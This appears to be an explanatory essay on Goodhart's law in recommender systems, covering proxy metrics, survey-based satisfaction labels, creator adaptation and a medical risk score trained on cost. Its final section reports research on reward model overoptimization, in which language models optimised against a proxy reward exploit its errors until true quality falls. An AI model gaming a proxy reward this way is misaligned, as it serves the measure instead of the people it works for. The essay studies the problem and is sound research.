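El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a user whose taste drifts towards what she has already seen. Each item is a number, and her underlying taste is 0.2. After each item she says whether she would like a higher or a lower number, and the program moves that way in steps that shrink over time. They tried 100,000 initial step sizes and scored each one twice over 100 rounds, using the true strength of the drift for the goal and a value that was too weak for the measure.

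Scores on the measure and the goal had a high correlation of 0.8. But the step size with the highest score on the measure, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, where the best possible score was 56,539.

The size of that collapse depends heavily on the scoring formula. Each round earns 1/(0.00001 + miss²) points, where the miss is the distance between the item and the user's taste at that moment. An exact match earns 100,000 points and a miss of 0.1 earns about 100. The best total for all 100 rounds is less than a single exact match would earn, so most of it may come from one near-perfect match. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer the example as a reason not to rule out the danger when a system influences its own data, and they don't claim that it is compelling evidence about real systems.

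### Creators who adapt to the ranking

Video creators also respond to a recommender, and they have more to gain from doing so than viewers do. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* argues that any proxy in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors.

In a simple example, three video makers spend 6, 8 and 10 hours on a video, and each spends one more hour on the title and thumbnail. An hour on the video adds one point of satisfaction and one point of clicks. An hour on the title and thumbnail adds two points of clicks and no satisfaction. The videos get 8, 10 and 12 points of clicks and 6, 8 and 10 of satisfaction, so clicks predict satisfaction exactly. When the service starts to rank videos by clicks, the makers move all their hours to titles and thumbnails. Clicks rise to 14, 18 and 22, and satisfaction falls to zero.

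This overstates the harm, since viewers would learn to avoid channels that disappoint them. The harm also depends on whether imitating the signal takes less work than earning it. If an hour on the thumbnail raised clicks by only half a point, the same ranking would push the makers to spend every hour on the video, and viewers would gain from the competition.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish people who already had their own aims from people whose aims the reward created. They call the second case the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A spammer, for example, already wants to sell pills and would exploit any ranking, while a video maker may switch to lurid thumbnails only because the ranking rewards clicks.

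John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that the same thing happens in neuroscience, economics and ecology. In their view, whenever selection or reward depends on an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that tends to make the proxy worse. For example, the brain relies on signals that usually accompany evolutionary fitness, and addictive drugs trigger those signals without improving fitness. They add that the failure is often only partial.

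In commentaries published alongside the article, one commentator objected that words such as "goal" and "agent" are misleading for such different phenomena. Another argued that natural selection isn't comparable to a person choosing between actions, because it only eliminates and does so without intention. Others agreed with the diagnosis and suggested relying on many different and changing proxies as a defence, much as the brain has separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating.

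The objection about intention matters in practice for recommenders. A model retrained on clicks doesn't intend to get clicks, and new labels will change its behaviour. But a video maker whose income depends on the ranking will work out what ranks well under the new labels and adapt again.

### Stronger models and the wrong goal

Steck and colleagues' warning that a stronger model can solve the wrong problem more accurately sounds like Goodhart's law. They add that the link between a short-term measure, such as plays, and long-term satisfaction may break in certain ranges, and that a powerful model can reach those ranges when a simpler one doesn't. A small example shows how this could happen:

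| Film | Plays per 100 showings | Viewers glad they watched |
|---|---|---|
| Drama 1 | 30 | 27 |
| Drama 2 | 34 | 17 |
| Comedy 1 | 20 | 18 |
| Comedy 2 | 40 | 8 |

A simple model that uses only the genre predicts 32 plays for a drama and 30 for a comedy, so it recommends one of the two dramas at random, which leaves 22 viewers glad on average. A stronger model that distinguishes all four films recommends Comedy 2, which gets 40 plays and leaves 8 viewers glad. The stronger model predicts the same label more accurately, but the simple model leaves more viewers glad because it lacks information about what makes Comedy 2 so tempting.

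That doesn't make weak models safer in general, because if viewers had been equally likely to enjoy whatever they played, the stronger model would have been better for them too. Steck and colleagues also found that small changes in how the training goal was defined could greatly change the recommendations. After repeated online tests, they revised both the models and the offline measures rather than going back to simpler models.

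Not every failed A/B test at Netflix is evidence for Goodhart's law. Steck and colleagues' other explanation is that the training data differ from the conditions after launch, which could cause a test to fail even if the label were perfect.

### A test for Goodhart failure

If people call every disappointing metric a case of Goodhart's law, no evidence can count against the law. Researchers can test whether the law applies by keeping the label fixed, varying how strongly they optimize the model to predict that label, and measuring the true outcome.

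Engineers at a service that predicts plays could assign members at random to four groups. The same model would pick the film with the highest predicted play rate from a random draw of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 candidates, depending on the group. The engineers would later ask all the members how satisfied they were with the evening. If the answers have a standard deviation of one star, about 1,600 answers per group would usually be enough to detect a difference of 0.1 stars between two groups.

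| As the number of candidates grows | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Predicted plays rise, satisfaction never moves | A poor label, with or without pressure |
| Satisfaction keeps rising, but by less than the predictions imply | Regressional error: correct the predictions and keep choosing |
| Satisfaction rises, then levels off | Weak Goodhart's law |
| Satisfaction rises, then falls | Strong Goodhart's law |

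A short experiment of this kind won't detect creators' responses, because creators adapt to the whole service, not to one group of members. To detect these responses, engineers could keep the group that sees random films and check every few months how well plays track satisfaction in that group. If the link weakens in a country where the ranking relies on plays but stays steady in one where it doesn't, the ranking is the likely cause.

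Several of the earlier failures aren't cases of Goodhart's law, because they would exist even if nobody pursued the measure. They include the weight RMSE gives to errors that can't change a recommendation list, the missing ratings for films people avoid, and the five-star documentaries that viewers pass over.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive user shows the pattern of strong Goodhart's law, though only in a model and not in measurements of real people. As content appeals more to both of her selves, her sessions keep getting longer, but her benefit peaks and then falls.

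The Twitter audit is harder to classify. Users wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the latest ones, which is what we would expect if ranking by engagement had gone too far. But a chronological feed isn't a weaker version of the same ranking, and predicted engagement may never have been a good guide to which political tweets people want. Researchers could test this by having the algorithm choose its ten tweets from 20, 200 and 2,000 candidates. If users liked its political choices more at first and then less as the pool grew, the gap would be a case of Goodhart's law.

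## Can a recommender be trained on satisfaction itself?

Engineers can only tell a Goodhart failure from a poor label by asking people how satisfied they were. A company that can do this for an experiment can also use the answers as labels. But very few people answer, and a recommender needs a score for every item it might show to every user. Companies have tried to make up for the missing answers by predicting them, by inferring value from several kinds of behaviour, and by predicting whether people will still use the service months later.

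### Asking a few people and predicting the rest

YouTube said in 2021 that it asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and counts the viewing time as "valued watchtime" only if they give four or five. It trains a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would have answered, and checks the predictions against real answers held back from training. The company gave no figure for their accuracy. It still uses surveys, and Search Engine Journal quotes Beaupré as saying that YouTube wants to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do.

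The predicted answer then becomes one term in the ranking score. In its simplest form,

$$\text{score} = \text{predicted engagement} + w \times \text{predicted satisfaction}$$

Suppose a recommender ranks videos by their engagement score plus *w* times the predicted chance of satisfying the viewer. Video A has an engagement score of 10 and a 30% chance of satisfying the viewer, and video B has 8 and 70%. If *w* is 2, A wins by 10.6 to 9.4. If *w* is 10, B wins by 15 to 13. A company can therefore survey its users, predict their answers well, and still recommend almost the same videos as before if *w* is small. If engineers choose *w* to maximize retention, then retention is the company's goal and the survey is a way of reaching it.

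Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a system for short videos. Facebook interrupts randomly chosen viewing sessions with the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" and a five-point scale. Engineers reduce the answers to yes or no and train a small model on them. Its inputs include the main ranking model's existing predictions, along with features of the user and the video. Videos with a high predicted match get a modest boost and those with a low one move down. Meta compares the new model with the rule it had used to guess people's interests:

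| Meta's own figures | Earlier rule | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the answers counted as a match, so a program that predicted no match for every video would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rule. Out of 1,000 videos, the new model would pick about 410, of which about 260 would match the viewer's interests, and it would miss about 130 other matches. That is a clear improvement, but more than a third of the model's picks would be wrong.

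Meta also reports an A/B test with over 10 million users, in which high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. These ratings are better evidence than the offline scores because they measure how people responded to the new recommendations. But the survey question was about interests, and a video can match a viewer's interest in sailing and still bore them.

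### Sparse answers and silent viewers

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" Li, He and colleagues at the company report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of those who see it click on it, so at most about one view in 10,000 produces an answer.

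If engineers mixed these answers into the ordinary training data, clicks and viewing time would overwhelm them. Li and colleagues instead add a small set of parameters for the survey. The answers change only these parameters, while behaviour changes only the main model, which can use what the extra parameters have learned. Another loss term pushes the main model to give the more satisfying of two videos a higher score.

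The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose that a video satisfies 600 of 1,000 viewers, and that 3% of the satisfied viewers answer the survey but only 1% of the others. The company then gets 18 positive answers and 4 negative ones, so the video seems to satisfy 82% of viewers instead of 60%. Kuaishou adds another selection effect by showing the survey only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. People who swipe away at once, who are probably among the least satisfied, never see the question.

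Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), another team at Meta, show the survey whether or not people skip the video. In *Retentive Relevance*, they also estimate each user's chance of answering from characteristics such as age, region and activity, and weight the answers accordingly. Engineers use the same correction for missing ratings. It fails if, among people who share these characteristics, the dissatisfied ones answer less often.

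*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a one-day workshop with 18 participants from industry and academia. Five of the seven platforms taking part said they already used surveys about individual items. One platform reported that its predictions of people's survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with their real answers.

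Some of the shortfall is noise in the answers, which no model could predict. Even a correlation of 0.2 is useful. If predictions and satisfaction both follow bell curves, picking the video with the highest predicted satisfaction out of 100 gains half a standard deviation of satisfaction over picking at random, compared with 2.5 standard deviations for perfect predictions.

A predicted survey answer is still a proxy for satisfaction, and ranking by it favours videos whose satisfaction the model overestimates. If the model's only inputs were predicted likes and viewing time, it would give the same score to any two videos that matched on both, even if people were glad they watched one and regretted the other. Training on survey answers would then change only how the model weights likes and viewing time. Adding features of the video itself can help distinguish such videos.

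### Which question to ask

Cunningham and colleagues warn that survey answers depend heavily on the wording. Several participants had found large differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Others struggled to get people to choose anything but the top two points of a five-point scale. Most posts, for example, meet a standard as low as "worth your time". YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

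Companies can also word a survey question to suit a decision they already want to make. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company adopted the "good for the world" question because the answers agreed with its other measures of misinformation.

Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions, each with roughly 60,000 to 76,000 answers from users in 18 countries. They then tested whether knowing a user's answer about one video helped predict if that user would come back the next day:

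| Information used | Accuracy in predicting next-day return |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| Adding "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| Adding "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% |
| Adding "How likely or unlikely are you to return… to view more posts like this?" | 83.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Its answers also shared little information with likes, viewing time and other behaviour, so the company learned something new from the survey.

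However, this test favours the survey questions whose answers best predict use, so a question about whether users expect to come back would probably do well. Someone who can't stop watching may truthfully answer "very likely" and wish it weren't so. A question about regret could measure satisfaction very well and still be rejected because it predicts use less accurately. A company that chooses its survey this way has gone back to predicting behaviour, now using survey answers.

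The result also seems at odds with Meta's claim that ranking by interest match improved retention on Reels. Both could be true, because a user's answer about one video may barely predict whether they return the next day, even if better choices across thousands of videos could bring people back.

### Inferring value from several behaviours

People who never answer a survey still click, reply and linger. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021), Milli, Belli and Hardt treat value as a latent variable, something that nobody records but that influences what people do. They want to rank items by the probability that the user values the item, given everything the user did with it:

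$$P(V = 1 \mid \text{behaviours})$$

Here *V* is 1 if the user values the item and 0 if not. The data show which behaviours tend to occur together, but not why. People may click, reply and linger because a tweet was useful or because it made them furious, so a model fitted to those records alone could just as well be measuring anger as value.

The researchers therefore need an anchor, a behaviour whose link to value they are willing to assume. On Twitter, they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that users never press it on something they value.

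An invented example shows how the anchor works. Suppose Twitter sends 1,000 notifications about tweets, users value half of them, and they press the button on 50. All 50 presses come from the 500 unvalued notifications, so people press the button on 10% of what they don't value. For any group of notifications, the valued share is then

$$1 - \frac{\text{share of the group with a press}}{\text{chance of a press on an unvalued notification}}$$

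Now suppose that users click on 300 notifications and press the button on 36 of them, or 12%. The formula then gives a probability of 1 − 0.12/0.10 = −0.2.

The impossible answer comes from treating clicks and presses as unrelated. People often click on a tweet to find out whether they want it, and press the button afterwards, so presses are more common among those who clicked. To correct for this, the researchers needed to know how often people click on things they don't value. They estimated this from notifications that Twitter had sent at random, which they assumed no one valued. If people clicked on 24% of those, then 120 of the 500 unvalued notifications got a click, and 36 presses out of 120 is 30%. The formula now gives 1 − 0.12/0.30, or 60%.

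The same 30% applies to what people do after clicking. If 100 of those who clicked also replied, and three of them pressed the button, then 90% of those who replied valued the item.

Milli, Belli and Hardt fitted their model to three days of data from millions of Twitter users. A version that treated all behaviours as unrelated, once value was fixed, gave negative probabilities for almost all of them. Another version left out the link between clicking and the button, and most behaviours then counted as evidence *against* value. The full model gave more sensible results:

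| What the user did | Probability that the user valued the tweet |
|---|---|
| Turned notifications off | 0% |
| Clicked on the notification | 65% |
| Watched the video | 77% |
| Followed a link | 84% |
| Replied | 93% |
| Lingered for more than 12 seconds | 95% |

The order means more than the percentages, which depend on an assumed starting probability of 50%. The model also captured differences that a fixed weight for each behaviour would miss. The probability rose to 91% if someone opened Twitter from a notification on the phone's home screen and then spent a long time in the app, but was 64% if they were already in the app when they clicked, presumably because they would have stayed anyway.

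The weak point is the anchor, the "See less often" button. A user might press it on a good tweet because five similar ones arrived that week. More seriously, users may press it when they are bored but not when they are angry. Suppose that 40 of the 100 people who replied did so in a rage, regretted it, and never thought of pressing the button. The valued share estimated from the three presses would still be 90%. The high score for replies is also worrying because Epstein and colleagues' study of X found that replies hardly matched people's values. That study covered a different kind of feed and a different outcome, but it suggests that the anchor may be missing something.

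Milli, Belli and Hardt don't claim to have settled the question. They checked whether the results matched their expectations, for example that a favourite should count for more than a click. They also recommend comparing the model's output with survey answers, interviewing users about why they press each button, and monitoring what happens after launch. They reject engagement as a test of the model because the model is meant to measure something else.

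### Predicting an outcome that arrives months later

A company could also wait to see which members stay, which is how Steck and colleagues say Netflix can measure a recommender's value. But half a year is too long for an engineer who has to choose between two versions this month, and a model can't learn from retention which of 200 recommendations led a member to stay.

The surrogate index, a method from the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, combines several early signals into a forecast of the late outcome. It takes three steps:

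1. Take past members whose outcome is known, and train a model to predict it from their first two weeks, using signals such as hours watched, titles finished and searches made.
2. Run an A/B test for two weeks and apply the model to every member in it.
3. Compare the average prediction in the two groups.

Writing *S* for the early signals and *Y* for the late outcome, the estimated effect is

$$\mathbb{E}[h(S) \mid \text{new version}] - \mathbb{E}[h(S) \mid \text{old version}], \qquad h(s) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s]$$

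This estimate equals the true effect only if the whole effect shows up in the early signals. Two members with the same signals in their first two weeks must have the same chance of staying, whichever version they used. The link between signals and outcome must also be the same in the test as in the past.

Suppose that members who watch a lot in their first two weeks have a 90% chance of still subscribing after six months, and that other members have a 70% chance. A new version of the recommender raises the share of heavy viewers from 50% to 60% by automatically starting episodes that people half regret watching. Only 85% of its heavy viewers still subscribe after six months.

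| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy viewers in the first two weeks | 50% | 60% |
| Retention that the index predicts | 80% | 82% |
| Actual retention after six months | 80% | 79% |

The index shows a gain of two percentage points when there is actually a loss of one. Including a survey answer among the early signals might have revealed the regret, which is a good reason to combine the methods.

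The effect of a ranking change on activity sometimes reverses over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment that, for a random group of users, removed some of the ranking terms that push down clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, viewing about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months. In both cases, an index based on a few weeks of activity could have ranked the wrong version higher.

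Engineers can check an index by applying it to old experiments whose long-term results they already know. Doing this for a whole ranking formula takes a lot of resources. Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to find the weights that maximise long-term retention. Experiments have to be large, long and numerous, so companies can try only a few combinations of weights. Estimates from ordinary records mix up the effect of the ranking with differences between users.

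Netflix's engineers have described a way to use the same idea in training. They give each recommendation a reward based on how the member responded to it, and design the reward to reflect long-term satisfaction better than a single play does. A member may take weeks to finish a series, so the engineers use predictions in place of responses that haven't arrived yet. People still have to decide what the reward should include, and the final check is still an A/B test on retention.

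### What happens when stated preferences affect the ranking

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison most directly. Some people received recommendations tailored to their actual preferences, and others received recommendations tailored to what they wished they preferred, their ideal preferences. People clicked somewhat less on the ideal recommendations, but felt better off and said they were more likely to use the service again. A company that tracked only clicks would have rejected the better version. However, the experiment recorded only whether people said they would return, so it leaves open whether the lower use would have lasted.

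Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, first elicited people's preferences and then had them make choices with personalised recommendations. When the algorithm served only the user's interests, people chose options that were worth more to them in expectation. The experiment shows that an algorithm can use stated preferences to help people choose better options. But because Schleef's concern is platforms that bias their recommendations, it does not show that such an algorithm would outperform one trained on engagement.

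Companies have run much larger tests, but with a milder change. Meta's teams added a predicted survey answer to an existing ranking score, while Kuaishou used the answers only in training. All of them kept the engagement signals:

| Test | What people said | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, interest match | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Li and colleagues, first setting | "Satisfied" +0.93%, "dissatisfied" −0.65% | Viewing time +0.56% |
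| Li and colleagues, second setting | "Satisfied" +0.53%, "dissatisfied" −1.13% | Viewing time +0.46% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues, intent to return | "Not interested" feedback −2.6% | Sessions per user +0.03% |

The tests at Kuaishou lasted seven days and the one by Bakhshi and colleagues lasted 14. In every row, stated opinion and use improved together. This suggests that the old rankings had room to improve on both, like the system with spare capacity in the previous section. It doesn't show that the two never conflict. A company is unlikely to launch or write up a change that made people happier but reduced viewing time, and a small adjustment in favour of satisfying videos doesn't test how much use people would give up for them.

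Removing predicted engagement from a ranking altogether can reduce use sharply. Cunningham and colleagues note that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed for three months in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. A chronological feed ignores stated preferences as well as predicted engagement, so we can't infer from these figures how much a good survey-based ranking would reduce use.

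Users may also rate individual items higher without becoming more satisfied overall. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions", and the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction with the platform rose by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. Workshop participants agreed that most ranking changes are too small to have a detectable effect on such measures. Either the changes do little for people, or satisfaction with a whole service depends mostly on other things.

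### Telling the recommender in words

Most platforms let users state preferences directly, with controls such as "see less like this", but Cunningham and colleagues report that only a few percent of users use them. The feedback from those users is still useful. Facebook used people's clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post to predict what others would dislike. When it ranked posts using those predictions, ratings on its "worth your time" survey rose by 3.3%.

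A language model could accept requests that existing buttons can't express. A user might write "less political shouting, more about restoring old boats, and nothing about work after eight", and the model would judge each post against the request. In the Twitter audit, GPT-4's judgements of tweets gave results similar to readers' own, so the judging step seems feasible. Some workshop participants expected such assistants to overcome the low use of controls. Others doubted that people who won't press a button would write full sentences, or that the assistant would know enough about each post. Both views were speculative. A written request also reflects what the user wanted when they wrote it, which may not be what would satisfy them later.

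Language models can also help predict how people would have answered surveys they didn't fill in. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) uses records of people's behavior and their explicit satisfaction scores to predict how satisfied they are with the AI-written summaries above search results. The method rewards a model for good intermediate reasoning as well as the right final score. But the output is still a predicted answer, with the same weakness as YouTube's or Meta's.

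### Are stated preferences only aspirations?

People may tell a survey what they would like to be true of themselves. The customers who rented documentaries and left them unwatched had also stated a preference, and a service that relied on it would have filled their homepages with films they kept putting off. On this view, behaviour is more reliable evidence of what people want than their survey answers.

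One reply is to survey viewers right after a video. They then report an experience they have just had, whereas adding a documentary to a list records a plan. Li and colleagues base their question on the theory of experienced utility, which holds that the best way to learn how something felt is to ask the person directly. Viewers may still be tempted to give a respectable answer. Survey designers sometimes get round that by asking whether a post would make *people* angry rather than whether it made the respondent angry, though the answer is then partly a guess about others.

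Another reply is that behaviour can be just as misleading. Boston University's *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short* describes an experiment that paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users spent more time with their families and reported feeling better, and many stayed away after the payments stopped. If their wish to use Facebook less had been only an aspiration, they would probably have gone straight back. The article concludes that many had been using it out of habit, and suggests that designers shift their algorithms from what people want towards what people think they should want.

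Choices also depend on how a company presents them. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues quote, only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to switch the setting on, but 35% left it on when it was the default. Neither figure shows a settled preference, and a company could defend either design by appealing to "what users choose".

Khambatta and colleagues' result is the most direct answer to the objection, because people felt better off after getting what they ideally wanted, not just when asked about it in advance. A sceptic could doubt this evidence because people use the same reflective judgement to state their ideals and to fill in the questionnaire afterwards. They do, but anyone who rejects people's own judgement of their experience has to say what else would show that they were better off, and a record of clicks can't show that.

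A platform need not recommend what viewers say satisfies them, even if their survey answers are honest and well measured. YouTube points out that a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so it gives its measures of reliability priority over the survey.

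## Does the same gap appear in medicine and in language models?

A hospital choosing patients for extra care has much the same problem as a service choosing films. It can't observe which patients would gain the most, so it trains a model on something its records contain. Companies that build chatbots similarly train them on people's choices between answers.

### A risk score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to decide who gets a place. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used commercial score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

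The researchers worked with a large academic hospital to study 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. A model scored each patient by using a year of their insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

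Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Test results also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at any given score.

The model predicted costs accurately for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But cost was a poor measure of illness, because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

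Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover doesn't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, work and childcare, and that Black patients' relationships with doctors also matter. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

A simple check of the programme's membership would have missed the problem, because the score seemed to favour Black patients. They made up about 12% of the sample and about 18% of the patients put forward automatically based on their score. But they were also sicker on average, with 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients.

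### Why more records would not have helped

Suppose hospitals spend $2,000 a year per condition on patients in group A and $1,600 on patients in group B. A group A patient with five conditions then costs $10,000, and a group B patient with six costs $9,600. A model that predicts cost perfectly ranks the healthier patient higher. Its squared error is already zero, so training it on more records would not change either prediction.

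A better fit can even make the ranking worse. Suppose the two groups are equally common at every level of illness, and a crude model uses only each patient's number of conditions. At the average cost of $1,800 per condition, it predicts $9,000 for the first patient and $10,800 for the second. Both predictions are wrong, but the sicker patient ranks higher. Adding past spending as an input lets the model distinguish the groups, so its error falls to zero and the order reverses. Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't prevent this, because past spending carries much of the same information.

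*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the high-needs programme and examines how the choice of inputs affects which patients a score identifies.

### What happened when the label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%:

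| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but all three predicted all the labels fairly well. The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, yet an engineer who compared the models on accuracy might have thought it unimportant.

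In a simulation from the same study, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side of the line were equally ill. The share of patients above the line who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, while a real score has to predict them a year ahead, so the 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the label.

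Doctors made the final decision on who enrolled, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing randomly among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

The company that made the score repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health and cost. With the same inputs and training method, the new label reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

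Even a perfect measure of illness would be a proxy, because the programme is meant to help the patients who would gain the most from it. Health systems assume that these are the sickest patients, but some very sick patients may already get all the help that extra nurses could give them.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later applied a measure called AEquity to the same problem, to catch such labels earlier. It reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to find which of the three labels led to the least bias. A hospital could use this method to avoid building a full model on a bad label, but only if its records also contain a better one.

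Milliman, a consulting firm that sells risk scores, tested two of its diagnosis-based models for Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. In 2020 it reported no sign of racial bias by Obermeyer and colleagues' definition. That is encouraging, though the firm was testing its own product. Diagnoses also depend on seeing a doctor, so if patients with poor access to care have undiagnosed illnesses, a comparison of recorded conditions will understate how sick they are.

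### How comparisons train a language model

A language model writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece using learned probabilities. Companies want its answers to be helpful but have no formula for helpfulness. So they show people two answers to the same request, record which one each person prefers, and train a reward model to predict these choices.

The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. Engineers usually assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two scores:

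$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice that the person made:

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

This is the same pairwise logistic loss that engineers use for films that a viewer did and didn't play.

If 73% of people prefer A, the loss is lowest when A leads by one point. If 90% prefer A, the best lead is 2.2 points. The lead therefore reflects how many people prefer an answer, not how strongly they prefer it. If 90% of people slightly prefer an answer with a friendly opening, that opening adds 2.2 points. If an answer avoids a dangerous mistake that few readers notice, and only 60% prefer it, it leads by just 0.4 points.

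The company can use these scores in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the program shows the user the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the program adjusts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the usual objective as

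$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda\,\text{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where *x* is the request, *y* the answer, π the language model in training and π_ref the model before this training began. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and λ sets the penalty for moving them.

A recommender can only select items from its catalogue, but a language model can write answers unlike any that people compared to train the reward model. The reward model then has little relevant data for scoring them.

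### When the true score starts to fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured what happens when a company pursues such a score too far. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been very expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and defined its score as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

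The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The researchers found a formula for each method that fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficient α governs how quickly the true score rises at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down later. The values of both can differ between the two methods. Setting the slope to zero gives the point at which the true score begins to fall:

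$$d_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta} \qquad d_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

For best-of-*n* sampling, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so we can work out how many answers are too many. The next table uses invented coefficients, with α equal to 1 for both reward models:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | True score with a stronger reward model (β = 0.2) | True score with a weaker one (β = 0.3) |
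|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | 0.16 |

The true score peaks at about 1,400 answers with the stronger reward model and at about 43 with the weaker one. Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers with both models.

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit the results when they tested it on up to 60,000. This makes it more convincing than a formula fitted only to results they already had.

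Larger reward models had a lower β, so the true score could rise further before it fell. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not help.

Two other results were less expected. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers had thought a larger model might exploit the reward model's errors sooner. The KL penalty also didn't raise the true score at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping the training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

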